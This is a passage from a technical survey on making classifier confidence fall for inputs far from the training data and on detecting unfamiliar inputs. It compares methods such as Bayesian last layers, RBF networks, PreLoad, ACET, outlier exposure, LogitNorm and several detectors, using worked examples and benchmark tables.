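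A Bayesian last layer avoids most of this. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared it with a method that treats all the weights as uncertain, using a linear approximation to the network. They adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews, and measured how well disagreement between sampled predictions separated wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC was 0.823 for the last layer and 0.842 for the whole network, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer method took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the whole network. This test used familiar reviews, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar text. On image tasks, which included unfamiliar pictures, the two methods were again about equal, and ensembles did best where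 training them was feasible.

Newer methods often learn the uncertainty during training instead of adding it afterwards. *probly* (2026) describes a software library for uncertainty methods that includes a variational last layer, where training adjusts both the mean and the covariance of the last-layer weights. This amounts to Bayesian logistic regression on learned features. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the library's tests ignore correlations between weights, greatly reducing the number of values to learn. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) proposes updating the last layer with an exact formula after each batch, aiming to match a conventionally trained and temperature-scaled layer in fewer passes over the data.

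MacKay's shortcut may also be too crude for language models. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which sampling from a Gaussian with all its correlations gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions than the shortcut.

The theory of remote inputs applies only partly to a transformer that normalises its features just before the last layer. Normalisation fixes the features' length, so neither the mean nor the variance of the score can keep growing. Averaging then lowers confidence only when the features point in a direction about which the last-layer weights are uncertain.

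No last-layer method can recover a difference that the earlier layers have erased, as with the dogs and trucks. In *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) argue that LoRA makes this worse, because its updates tend to collapse towards a single direction even when they could use several. They replaced LoRA with adapters whose directions must stay at right angles to one another, and trained these together with a variational last layer. On Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this gave better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on common-sense reasoning tasks, including some outside the training distribution. Each answer needed only one pass through the main model, followed by many samples of the last layer, which take little compute.

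## Which models and training methods make confidence fall with distance?

Averaging over uncertain weights usually leaves confidence far from the data at a level nobody chose. A developer can instead change the scores themselves by using scores that fade with distance, adding an extra class whose score grows faster than the others, training the network to be unsure about noise or unrelated images, or capping the scores. Fading scores and the extra class have proofs about inputs far from the data. Training on noise or unrelated images and capping the scores lack such proofs, but they often work better on ordinary photographs than that would suggest.

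### Scores that fade with distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network places a bump on each training example and adds up the bumps. Its score for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl · e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where x_l is a training example, α_kl is its weight for class k, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every example all the bumps are almost zero, so the classes have nearly equal scores and the softmax gives each a probability of about 1/K.

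Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest total. No two scores can then differ by more than A·e^(−γr²). It follows that every class's probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

In a one-dimensional version of the running example, with one training example at each class centre, γ = 1, and a weight of 4 on each class's own bump, confidence is 0.981 at x₁ = 1, 0.813 at x₁ = 2 and 0.518 at x₁ = 3. A is 8, so for ε = 0.01 the formula gives r = 2.45. Beyond x₁ = 3.45, confidence cannot exceed 51%.

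The developer still has to choose γ. With γ = 0.01 and weights of 100, confidence at the class centres is again 98%, but the guaranteed distance grows from 2.45 to 30.4. The developer can't tell from the two training examples which setting is better.

### Open space risk

Researchers met the same problem in open-set recognition, where an input may belong to none of the known classes. A linear support vector machine (SVM) assigns a class to everything on one side of a plane. In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure how much of that region has no support in the data:

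open space risk = labelled volume far from the training examples / total labelled volume

Both volumes count only points inside a large ball around the data, since they could otherwise be infinite. In the two-dimensional running example, suppose the ball is a disc of radius 100 and "far" means more than 3 units from the centre of class R. The classifier labels half the disc as R, an area of about 15,700. Only about 20 of that is within 3 units of the class centre, so the open space risk is 99.9%.

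Scheirer and colleagues reduced the labelled region by adding a second boundary parallel to the first. If R ends at x₁ = 3, the labelled area falls to about 600 and excludes the input (10, 0). But the strip still extends forever along x₂, so it contains (1, 1000), and the open space risk in the disc is still 97%. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) makes the same criticism of such strips.

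The measure treats all remote points alike, however rarely inputs occur there, so diagnosing diabetes from a glucose reading of 25 counts as a risk. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out how common each class is and how serious each mistake would be, because nobody knows these things for unknown classes.

In 2014, Scheirer and two co-authors proposed a stricter requirement called compact abating probability. The probability that an input belongs to a class must fall as the input moves away from the known data, so that a threshold accepts only a bounded region. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) describes how their Weibull-calibrated SVM meets this requirement in two stages. A one-class SVM, which models the class by itself, rejects any input with an estimated probability below 0.001. A second SVM separates the class from the others, and Weibull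 curves, which describe extreme values, turn its scores into probabilities. The recommended threshold for the second stage depends on how many unknown classes the system will meet, which developers can rarely know.

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, proved that sums of functions that fade with distance from the training data can also reduce open space risk to zero. With a high enough threshold, each function accepts only a bounded region, and the union of finitely many bounded regions is bounded. But they warn that at that threshold the system may recognise few new examples of the class.

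Adding a reject option or a distance measure doesn't by itself make confidence fall with distance. Bendale and Boult note that rejecting inputs near a linear SVM's boundary doesn't control open space risk, because the SVM still accepts remote inputs that are far from the boundary. They also criticise a classifier that measures the distance to each class centre and then applies a softmax. If each score is minus half the squared distance, the squared terms cancel, as they did for the equal Gaussians, and the scores are effectively linear again. The RBF network avoids this because its bumps shrink to zero before the softmax is applied.

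An RBF kernel's output falls toward zero far from the training data, leaving only the constant that the SVM adds. If that constant is positive, the SVM accepts every input far enough away. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) worked out exactly when the accepted region is bounded in *Open-Set Support Vector Machines*.

### What the features must preserve

These guarantees apply to distance in the space where the bumps lie. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so developers usually apply the fading scores to a network's features. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced an early method of this kind, OpenMax. It averages each class's activation vectors, fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances of training examples from that average, and lowers the class's probability for inputs unusually far from it. In their survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult,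 Cruz and colleagues (2019) still judged existing techniques "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs, especially for deep networks".

A confidence score that falls with distance can't help if the network's earlier layers map dogs and trucks to the same features. Two methods from 2020, DUQ and SNGP, therefore change both the output layer and the features.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) gives each class a centre in feature space and a score of e^(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance to that centre and σ sets the width. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be near zero when an input is far from every centre. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) makes the last layer an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features up to a ceiling. In an exact Gaussian process with RBF bumps, the average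 score also returns to zero far from those features. This is only approximately true of SNGP, because it approximates the bumps with a fixed set of cosine waves, which don't fade with distance.

Both methods need features h(x) that roughly preserve distances between inputs:

a·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b·‖x − x′‖

The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from causing large jumps. DUQ encourages both limits with a penalty on how sharply its outputs respond to the input. SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch a vector. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so if g stretches distances by at most a factor of c, the block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

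The lower limit can become very weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't satisfy the limit for all inputs, because it must give some different inputs the same output. Preserving pixel distances also doesn't ensure that the features separate dogs from trucks.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues tested a related method, DDU, in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024). DDU fits Gaussians to a network's features and flags inputs where their density is low. It perfectly detected random noise multiplied by 10,000. But on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, DDU also accepted 71.0% of photographs from CIFAR-100, while ordinary softmax confidence accepted 58.8%. They fitted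 the Gaussians to the features of a normally trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how well DDU works on features that preserve distance.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues' own method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. The known classes keep their linear scores, but the extra class's score depends on the squares of the features:

s_extra = v₁h₁² + v₂h₂² + … + v_d·h_d² + c

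Every weight v_j must be positive. If the features grow in proportion to distance, the known classes' scores grow at most linearly with distance, while the extra score grows with the square of distance.

Suppose R scores x₁, L scores −x₁ (a difference of 2x₁, as in the running example), and the extra class scores 0.2x₁² − 3. The probability of R is 0.864 at x₁ = 1, 0.983 at x₁ = 3 and 0.953 at x₁ = 5. The extra class becomes more probable than R at about x₁ = 7.1, and by x₁ = 10 the probability of R is 0.001. The "none of these" calculation required the same kind of curved score, but here the shape of the curve comes from training on outliers rather than from an assumed density.

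Rashid and colleagues proved that with this extra class, a known class's confidence can't approach 1 along any ray from the origin. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class eventually gets the highest confidence along almost every ray. They assume that no two features grow at the same rate along the ray. Two ReLUs that are switched off there violate this assumption because both stay at zero, but the argument needs only one feature that keeps growing. If all the features level off, confidence does too, possibly at a high value.

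An ordinary reject class has no such guarantee because its score is linear in the features, like the scores of the other classes. Far along a ray, the class with the largest slope has the highest score, and training doesn't ensure that this is the reject class in every direction. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The middle three columns show the percentage of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the 95% setting. Outlier exposure trains the network to assign equal probability to the known classes on unrelated images.

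| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Average of six ordinary test sets | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on familiar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100.0 | 51.1 | 58.8 | 94.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 33.4 | 95.5 |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0 | 5.7 | 26.5 | 92.8 |
| PreLoad, trained from scratch | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.3 | 93.5 |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 12.0 | 35.9 | 94.5 |

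The 20.0% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five training runs. Its large error bar suggests that one network accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none. For networks trained on house numbers, the average was 80%. An ordinary extra class can therefore reject remote inputs, but whether it does seems to depend on the random start. It also depended on direction for networks trained on digits, which accepted none of the magnified noise but 99.9% of inputs equally far away in random directions.

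PreLoad and the ordinary extra class performed about equally well on ordinary images. Both learned from the same 300,000 unrelated images, which probably explains most of their success there. The squared features mainly provide the guarantee at great distances. Both methods also flag inputs by the probability of the extra class instead of the highest class probability, which gives them an advantage over plain confidence and outlier exposure.

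The extra class can reduce accuracy. With 100 classes, training PreLoad from scratch lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 71.9%. When PreLoad was added to a trained network and both were fine-tuned, accuracy fell only to 76.8%, but detection was worse.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed the training data. Their simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise. It minimises

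average log loss on real images + λ · average of log(highest class probability) on noise

The second term is lowest when the model assigns all classes equal probability. Half of the noise images are training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half are random pixels. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds and stretched their contrast.

CEDA lowered average confidence on such noise to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but small changes to the noise could raise it again. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) therefore optimises each noise image during training to make the network's confidence as high as possible, as in the test described earlier but in 40 steps instead of 200. It then trains the network to give low confidence on the resulting image.

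| Training images | Confidence on optimised noise, plain | CEDA | ACET | Scaling factor for 99.9% confidence, plain | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 1.5 | 3 × 10^15 |
| House numbers | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

ACET almost eliminated overconfidence on optimised noise, with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. But an ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem about remote inputs applies. The last two columns show the median factors from the earlier scaling test. On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the factor from 8.1 to 45.3, but the network still became overconfident.

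ACET helped more within the range of valid pixel values than these factors suggest. When Hein and colleagues clipped the magnified images back to that range, the share classified with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 it fell from 99.8% to zero, even though the scaling factor hadn't changed. The house-number network did worse, with 50.2% still above 95% confidence.

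Training a network to be unsure about noise also made it less confident on some real images. With ACET, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like its training images, confidence was 0.764 with or without ACET. Training on noise can teach a network to recognize images that lack natural structure, but not well-formed photographs of unknown objects.

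### Training on real outliers

Outlier exposure, introduced in 2018, uses real images in place of noise. Its training loss penalizes unequal class probabilities on these outliers. The penalty applies only to the outliers in the collection, so it doesn't control confidence far from the data. In experiments by Rashid and colleagues, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure accepted all the noise multiplied by 10,000.

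Newer versions often change the outliers. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare several in *AOE*: MixOE blends outliers with familiar images, DOE generates harder outliers, and DAL searches for the worst case near the outlier distribution. Harder outliers can make ordinary classification less accurate. On a task with 200 classes of photographs, accuracy was 79.9% with DOE and 86.4% with ordinary training.

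Wan and colleagues changed the target instead. An outlier such as a school bus can look more like a truck than like a cat, and a target of equal probabilities discards this information. Their method, AOE, softens the network's own prediction for the outlier with a learned temperature and uses the result as the target. If the prediction is 90% truck, 5% cat and 5% dog, a temperature of 3 gives a target of about 57%, 22% and 22%. Another term in the loss pushes the softened prediction towards equal probabilities.

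AOE generally improved detection, especially for images unlike the training data. With 100 classes, it cut the share of such images accepted at the 95% setting from 54.8% to 46.1%. AOE makes outliers easier to separate from familiar images, but it doesn't require the network to be completely unsure about them, since a confidence target of 57% is still well above chance.

### Putting a ceiling on the scores

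The simplest way to limit confidence is to cap the score, for example by replacing s with 3·tanh(s/3), which never exceeds 3. In the running example, the confidence becomes 0.852 at x₁ = 1, 0.947 at x₁ = 3 and 0.953 at x₁ = 10. Confidence no longer approaches 1, but it is still highest for the farthest input. Capping the scores of a trained two-class model doesn't change the order of the inputs, because the cap is another squashing function.

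A cosine classifier scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the class's weight vector, multiplied by a constant. The score doesn't depend on the length of either vector, so scaling up the features doesn't change the confidence. But an input far from the training data gets the same confidence as a familiar one if their feature vectors point in the same direction.

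Logit normalisation (LogitNorm) divides the whole vector of scores by its length ‖s‖ and by a temperature τ:

s̃_k = s_k / (τ‖s‖)

With K classes, the highest possible confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−√(K/(K−1))/τ))

For ten classes this is 24% at τ = 1, 95.6% at τ = 0.2 and 99.98% at τ = 0.1. A low temperature allows the same high confidence on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

In a two-class linear classifier, normalisation can remove all the information about distance. If the score for class R is x₁ and the score for class L is −x₁, the normalised scores for any positive x₁ are 0.707/τ and −0.707/τ. With τ = 1, confidence is 80.4% at both x₁ = 0.001 and x₁ = 1,000.

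The benefit comes from normalisation's effect on training. Ordinary training can lower the loss by lengthening the score vector, as Soudry and colleagues showed for separable data. With LogitNorm, length doesn't affect the loss, so the network can lower the loss only by improving the vector's direction. Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm also pushed the features towards the origin and squeezed them into fewer directions, which made some detectors based on those features less effective.

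Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the scores by the average distance between the features and the decision boundaries:

D(z) = average over the other classes i of |s_p − s_i| / ‖w_p − w_i‖

where z is the feature vector and p is the predicted class. LogitNorm's divisor is close to zero only near the origin, apart from the effect of the constants. D(z) is zero wherever all the classes tie, which for ten classes and 512 features is a space of 503 dimensions. Ding and colleagues argue that this leaves the features much more room and prevents the collapse.

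Dividing by distance from the boundary doesn't make confidence depend on familiarity either. With two classes, the distance cancels and the normalised scores always differ by ‖w_R − w_L‖, so every input in the running example gets the same confidence, 88.1%. With more classes and evenly spaced weight vectors, the predicted class's average lead over the other classes is fixed. Confidence then falls only when some of the other classes' scores are much closer to the predicted class's score than the rest are.

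Training with ELogitNorm nevertheless changed the features in a useful way. On CIFAR-10, a detector that uses only distances between features accepted 24.3% of clearly different images after ordinary training and 15.2% after ELogitNorm. A ceiling on confidence can't explain this improvement, because the detector doesn't use confidence.

The ceiling also disappears if the developer normalises the scores only during training, because a ReLU network's scores can then grow without limit in use. This choice also affects calibration. The ELogitNorm network had an expected calibration error of 1.8% with its scores divided by D(z) and 26.7% without the division, compared with 3.3% for an ordinary network.

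### Which approach suits which inputs?

| Approach | What it guarantees far away | Accuracy on familiar data | Outliers needed? | Unfamiliar inputs close to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading scores | Equal probabilities for an RBF network, in the space where it measures distance | Unchanged for DDU, which leaves the trained classifier alone | No | Depends on the features |
| Extra class with squared features | The extra class wins along almost every ray if the features keep growing | 0.4 to 5.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Yes | Depends on the outliers |
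| Training on noise or outliers | Nothing for a ReLU network | Usually within a point, but several points lower in some versions | Yes, though noise is easy to make | Noise helps little, and real outliers help if they are similar |
| Bounded scores | A ceiling, which may be close to 1 | Usually up to a point lower | No | Mixed, sometimes worse than ordinary training |

Ding et al. and Wan et al. used the same benchmark, so their results are roughly comparable. The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% setting. "Near" images resemble the training classes and "far" images show clearly different things, but both kinds have ordinary pixel values.

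| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.2 | 31.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
| LogitNorm | 29.3 | 13.8 | 62.9 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 25.3 |
| ELogitNorm | 26.5 | 13.7 | 59.5 | 46.9 | 55.0 | 25.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| AOE | 17.4 | 10.6 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 33.1 |

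Normalising the scores worked well on far images without needing outliers, and on ImageNet-200 it clearly beat the methods that used them. On near images, it improved detection with ten classes but worsened it with 100. Ding and colleagues suggest that their method works less well when the decision boundaries are inaccurate, and the CIFAR-100 network classified only about three quarters of familiar images correctly.

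Training with real outliers greatly improved results on near images for both CIFAR datasets, but some of the gain may be due to the choice of outliers. The outliers and one of the two near test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, though they shared no classes. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure lowered the rate on near images by only about two points.

Rashid and colleagues used a different collection of outliers. They took networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested them on photographs from CIFAR-10. Using ordinary softmax confidence, the networks accepted 79.2% of the photographs, and none of the eight alternatives they tried did better.

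## How well do separate detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A developer can leave the classifier's confidence unchanged and compute a second number, the rating, to decide whether to trust it. If the rating falls below a threshold, the system withholds the label and sends the input to a person. The detectors in this section work on networks that are already trained, so they don't change the labels or the accuracy. Some rate an input by the scores the network gives it, and others by where its features lie. These two kinds treat inputs far from the training data in opposite ways.

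### Ratings computed from the scores

The simplest rating is the confidence itself, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability. Two alternatives skip the softmax:

maximum logit = the largest of s_1, …, s_K

energy rating = log(e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

Both keep information that the softmax discards. Scores of 4 and 0 give the same confidence as scores of −20 and −24, but their energy ratings differ, at 4.02 and −19.98 respectively. The energy rating therefore correctly marks an input as unfamiliar when all its scores are strongly negative.

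With K classes, the energy score is at least as high as the maximum logit and at most log K higher, which is 6.9 for a thousand classes. When the logits are large, the two are nearly the same.

If we leave out the constants, multiplying the features by t also multiplies every score by t. When the highest score is positive, the maximum logit therefore grows in proportion to t, as does the energy rating, apart from the small gap between the two. Confidence tends to 1. All three detectors end up rating a remote input as more familiar than any training example. Skipping the softmax avoids rounding to exactly 1, but the scores still grow linearly.

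### Ratings based on distance

The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class, usually with a shared covariance matrix Σ, and measures the distance to the nearest class mean μ_k:

d(z)² = smallest over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. If one feature normally varies by 1 and another by 10, a deviation of 5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It uses the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, so it has to store the training features and search them.

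Both detectors give more distant inputs lower ratings. If the features grow by a factor of t, both distances grow roughly in proportion to t when t is large, so a sufficiently remote input fails any fixed threshold.

In some networks, unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors, which the Mahalanobis detector can wrongly score as familiar. Suppose there are 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a class mean of length 5. A member of the class typically lies about 10 units from the mean, because small deviations in 100 directions add up. A vector of length 3 in a random direction lies only about 5.8 units away, so it scores as more typical than the class's own members.

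Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to the same length before fitting the Gaussians. Unfamiliar inputs with short feature vectors become easier to detect because only the direction of each vector counts, and detection improved across the networks they tested. But, as in density-aware calibration, discarding the length means the detector can no longer use it to recognise inputs far from the training data.

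### An example where the two kinds disagree

The two coordinates of the running example can serve as features, with a score of x₁ for class R and −x₁ for class L. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so Mahalanobis distance is the same as ordinary distance.

| Input | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy rating | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a class centre | 0.881 | 1 | 1.13 | 0 |
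| (0, 1), on the boundary | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| (10, 0) | 1.000 | 10 | 10.00 | 9 |
| (1, 1000) | 0.881 | 1 | 1.13 | 1,000 |

When each threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the three detectors that use scores reject only inputs within about 0.1 units of the boundary. The distance detector rejects inputs more than about 2.3 units from both class centres. It gives a different result from the other three for every input in the table except the class centre.

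The input (0, 1) has an uncertain label, so a person may well want to check it, but it is an ordinary member of the population and the distance detector is right to accept it. The detector should also reject the other two inputs if they come from a faulty sensor or some other outside source, but not if they resemble the patient with a glucose reading of 25.

### Why a detector based on the boundary can work

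Liu and Qin designed a detector, fDBD (fast decision boundary based detector), that treats closeness to the boundary as suspicious. Its rating is

D(z) / ‖z − m‖

where D(z) is the average distance to the decision boundaries, by which ELogitNorm also divides the scores, and m is the mean of the training features. Each distance in the average runs to the plane where the predicted class ties with another class i. That can be less than the distance to the region where class i actually wins, because a third class may lie in between. But the planes are easy to compute. In Liu and Qin's tests, the detector added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds the classifier took per image, while searching for the exact distances took almost a second.

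As an input moves out along a ray, its distance from the boundaries and its distance from the mean grow at the same rate, so the rating levels off at a constant. In the running example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) both get a rating of 1, the highest possible, while (0, 1) gets 0 and (1, 1000) gets 0.001. Because the rating depends on direction, the detector accepts a remote input that lies in the direction of a class.

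Detecting unfamiliar images by their distance from the decision boundaries works on benchmarks because most unfamiliar benchmark images have features close to those boundaries. The exceptions tend to lie far from the mean of the training features. Dividing the distance from the boundaries by the distance from the mean compares these exceptions with familiar images that are equally far from the mean.

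Liu and Qin tested this in 2024 on a ResNet-50 with four collections of unfamiliar images. The division raised the AUROC on all four, by between 1.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Distance from the mean by itself gave AUROCs between 41.9% and 59.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Distance from the overall mean was therefore almost no evidence that one of these images was unfamiliar, and ignoring it did little harm. Their theoretical argument assumes round Gaussian classes and covers only features between one and five standard deviations from the mean, so it also leaves out more remote inputs.

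### Results on easy and hard images

Recent results depend heavily on how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds an especially hard test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. ImageNet's validation set contains 2,597 photographs that an earlier review could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators checked these using reverse image searches and a language model's descriptions, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These photographs came through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different source or style.

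The study tested 21 detectors on eight networks. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% setting for the oldest network and for EVA-02, the most accurate. Each number is from the detector that did best on that collection.

| Unfamiliar images | Resemblance to training classes | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | Low | 31.4 | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | Low | 44.9 | 5.8 |
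| NINCO, checked by hand | High | 59.4 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | High | 64.1 | 18.8 |
| SSB-hard | High | 73.1 | 33.1 |
| The 655 photographs from inside ImageNet | Very high | 80.2 | 65.0 |

With better networks, detectors are nearly perfect on the easy collections of unfamiliar images, but not on the hardest one. Detectors do worse in practice than even these figures suggest, because a developer has to choose a detector before knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive.

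Some older collections, however, make detectors look worse than they are because they include photographs of ImageNet objects, which a detector should accept. Across eleven collections, using samples without such photographs lowered EVA-02's average from 22.6% to 12.2%.

The next table compares the main detectors on the 655 hardest photographs. Random guessing would accept 95% of them. DINOv3 is a very large network that learned from unlabelled images, with a linear classifier trained on its features.

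| Detector | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.8 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.0 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Energy | 88.9 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| fDBD | 89.3 | 71.6 | 82.1 |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to about four points, so many of the differences are too small to matter. The exception is plain Mahalanobis distance, which is barely better than guessing on DINOv3 but among the best detectors on EVA-02. The lowest rate for any of the eight networks was 64.4%, from a variant of Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3.

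### Does any detector win throughout?

No detector works best on every network. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank when *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. But when Ding and colleagues used it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE accepted 80.3% of similar unfamiliar images and 67.5% of clearly different ones as familiar. Plain confidence accepted 48.2% and 31.7%, nearest neighbours 34.0% and 24.3%, and fDBD 35.1% and 23.8%.

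The 56 networks had the same architecture and training images, and differed mainly in how they were trained. The pairing of network and detector still explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34%. SCALE did close to its best on the standard version of the network, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. fDBD's AUROC averaged only about two points lower on the other versions than on the standard one, which makes it a safer choice for a network with an unusual training history.

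Very strange inputs aren't reliably easy to detect either. The study found that results varied more on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, than on images similar to ImageNet's. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also warns that some detectors can still fail on such extreme inputs. The geometry would lead us to expect this, since some ratings rise with distance from the training data and others fall.

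One remedy is to combine the two kinds. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) split each feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder doesn't affect that class's score, but they found that its direction tends to be similar for members of the same class. Their detector measures how well a new input's remainder matches the average direction for its predicted class, puts this measure and the energy rating on a common scale, and adds them.

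Across five combinations of network and training data, CORE had the highest average AUROC, 84.9%, and came first in three. Normalised Mahalanobis distance averaged 83.6%, energy 80.6% and confidence 79.2%. Nearest neighbours averaged 72.7%, mostly because the method scored 44.8%, worse than guessing, on one vision transformer.

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE flags an input if either part of its score looks wrong, but it can fail to flag an input far from the training data. The match in direction can't fall below −1, while the energy keeps growing as the input moves out along a ray, so their sum eventually exceeds any threshold.

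### Density models and the images they prefer

If distance in feature space is unreliable, a detector can instead model the inputs directly and flag any with a low probability density. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 and 2019 in which deep generative models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. They found that the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, can also fail badly as a detector.

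Even a density model that describes the familiar images exactly can fail in the same way. Suppose these images have 10,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of an image is a constant minus half its squared length, and a typical squared length is 10,000. If unfamiliar images have lower contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5, their squared length is about 2,500, so their log density is about 3,750 higher. The model therefore assigns practically every unfamiliar image a higher density than every familiar one.

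The densest point is a uniform grey image, which the familiar source would almost never produce. A detector can therefore flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. This catches the low-contrast images but misses an image with one pixel at 100 and the rest at 0, whose squared length is exactly typical. Li and colleagues object that different definitions of a typical input can behave very differently, and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

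Fitting the density model more closely to the features doesn't reliably improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance in steps towards that of a spherical Gaussian, and detection improved at every step.

Their earlier example, with familiar inputs centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones at 2, shows how this can happen. A density model correctly centred at 0 has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving its centre far to the left makes it describe the familiar data very badly, but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible for these inputs. The shifted model ranks inputs by how far left they lie, which is the right order here because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right of the familiar ones. If they lay to the left instead, the same model would do worse than guessing.

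### What can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

No detector trained on familiar inputs is guaranteed a low error rate on every possible source of unfamiliar ones. If a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, an outside source could produce only inputs of the kind it accepts, and the detector would accept them all. Familiar training data can't rule out such a source, however many examples there are.

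Even when the distribution of unfamiliar inputs is known, a detector can accept many of them. In the example with centres at 0 and 2, the two distributions overlap, so the best possible detector still accepts 36% of unfamiliar inputs when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

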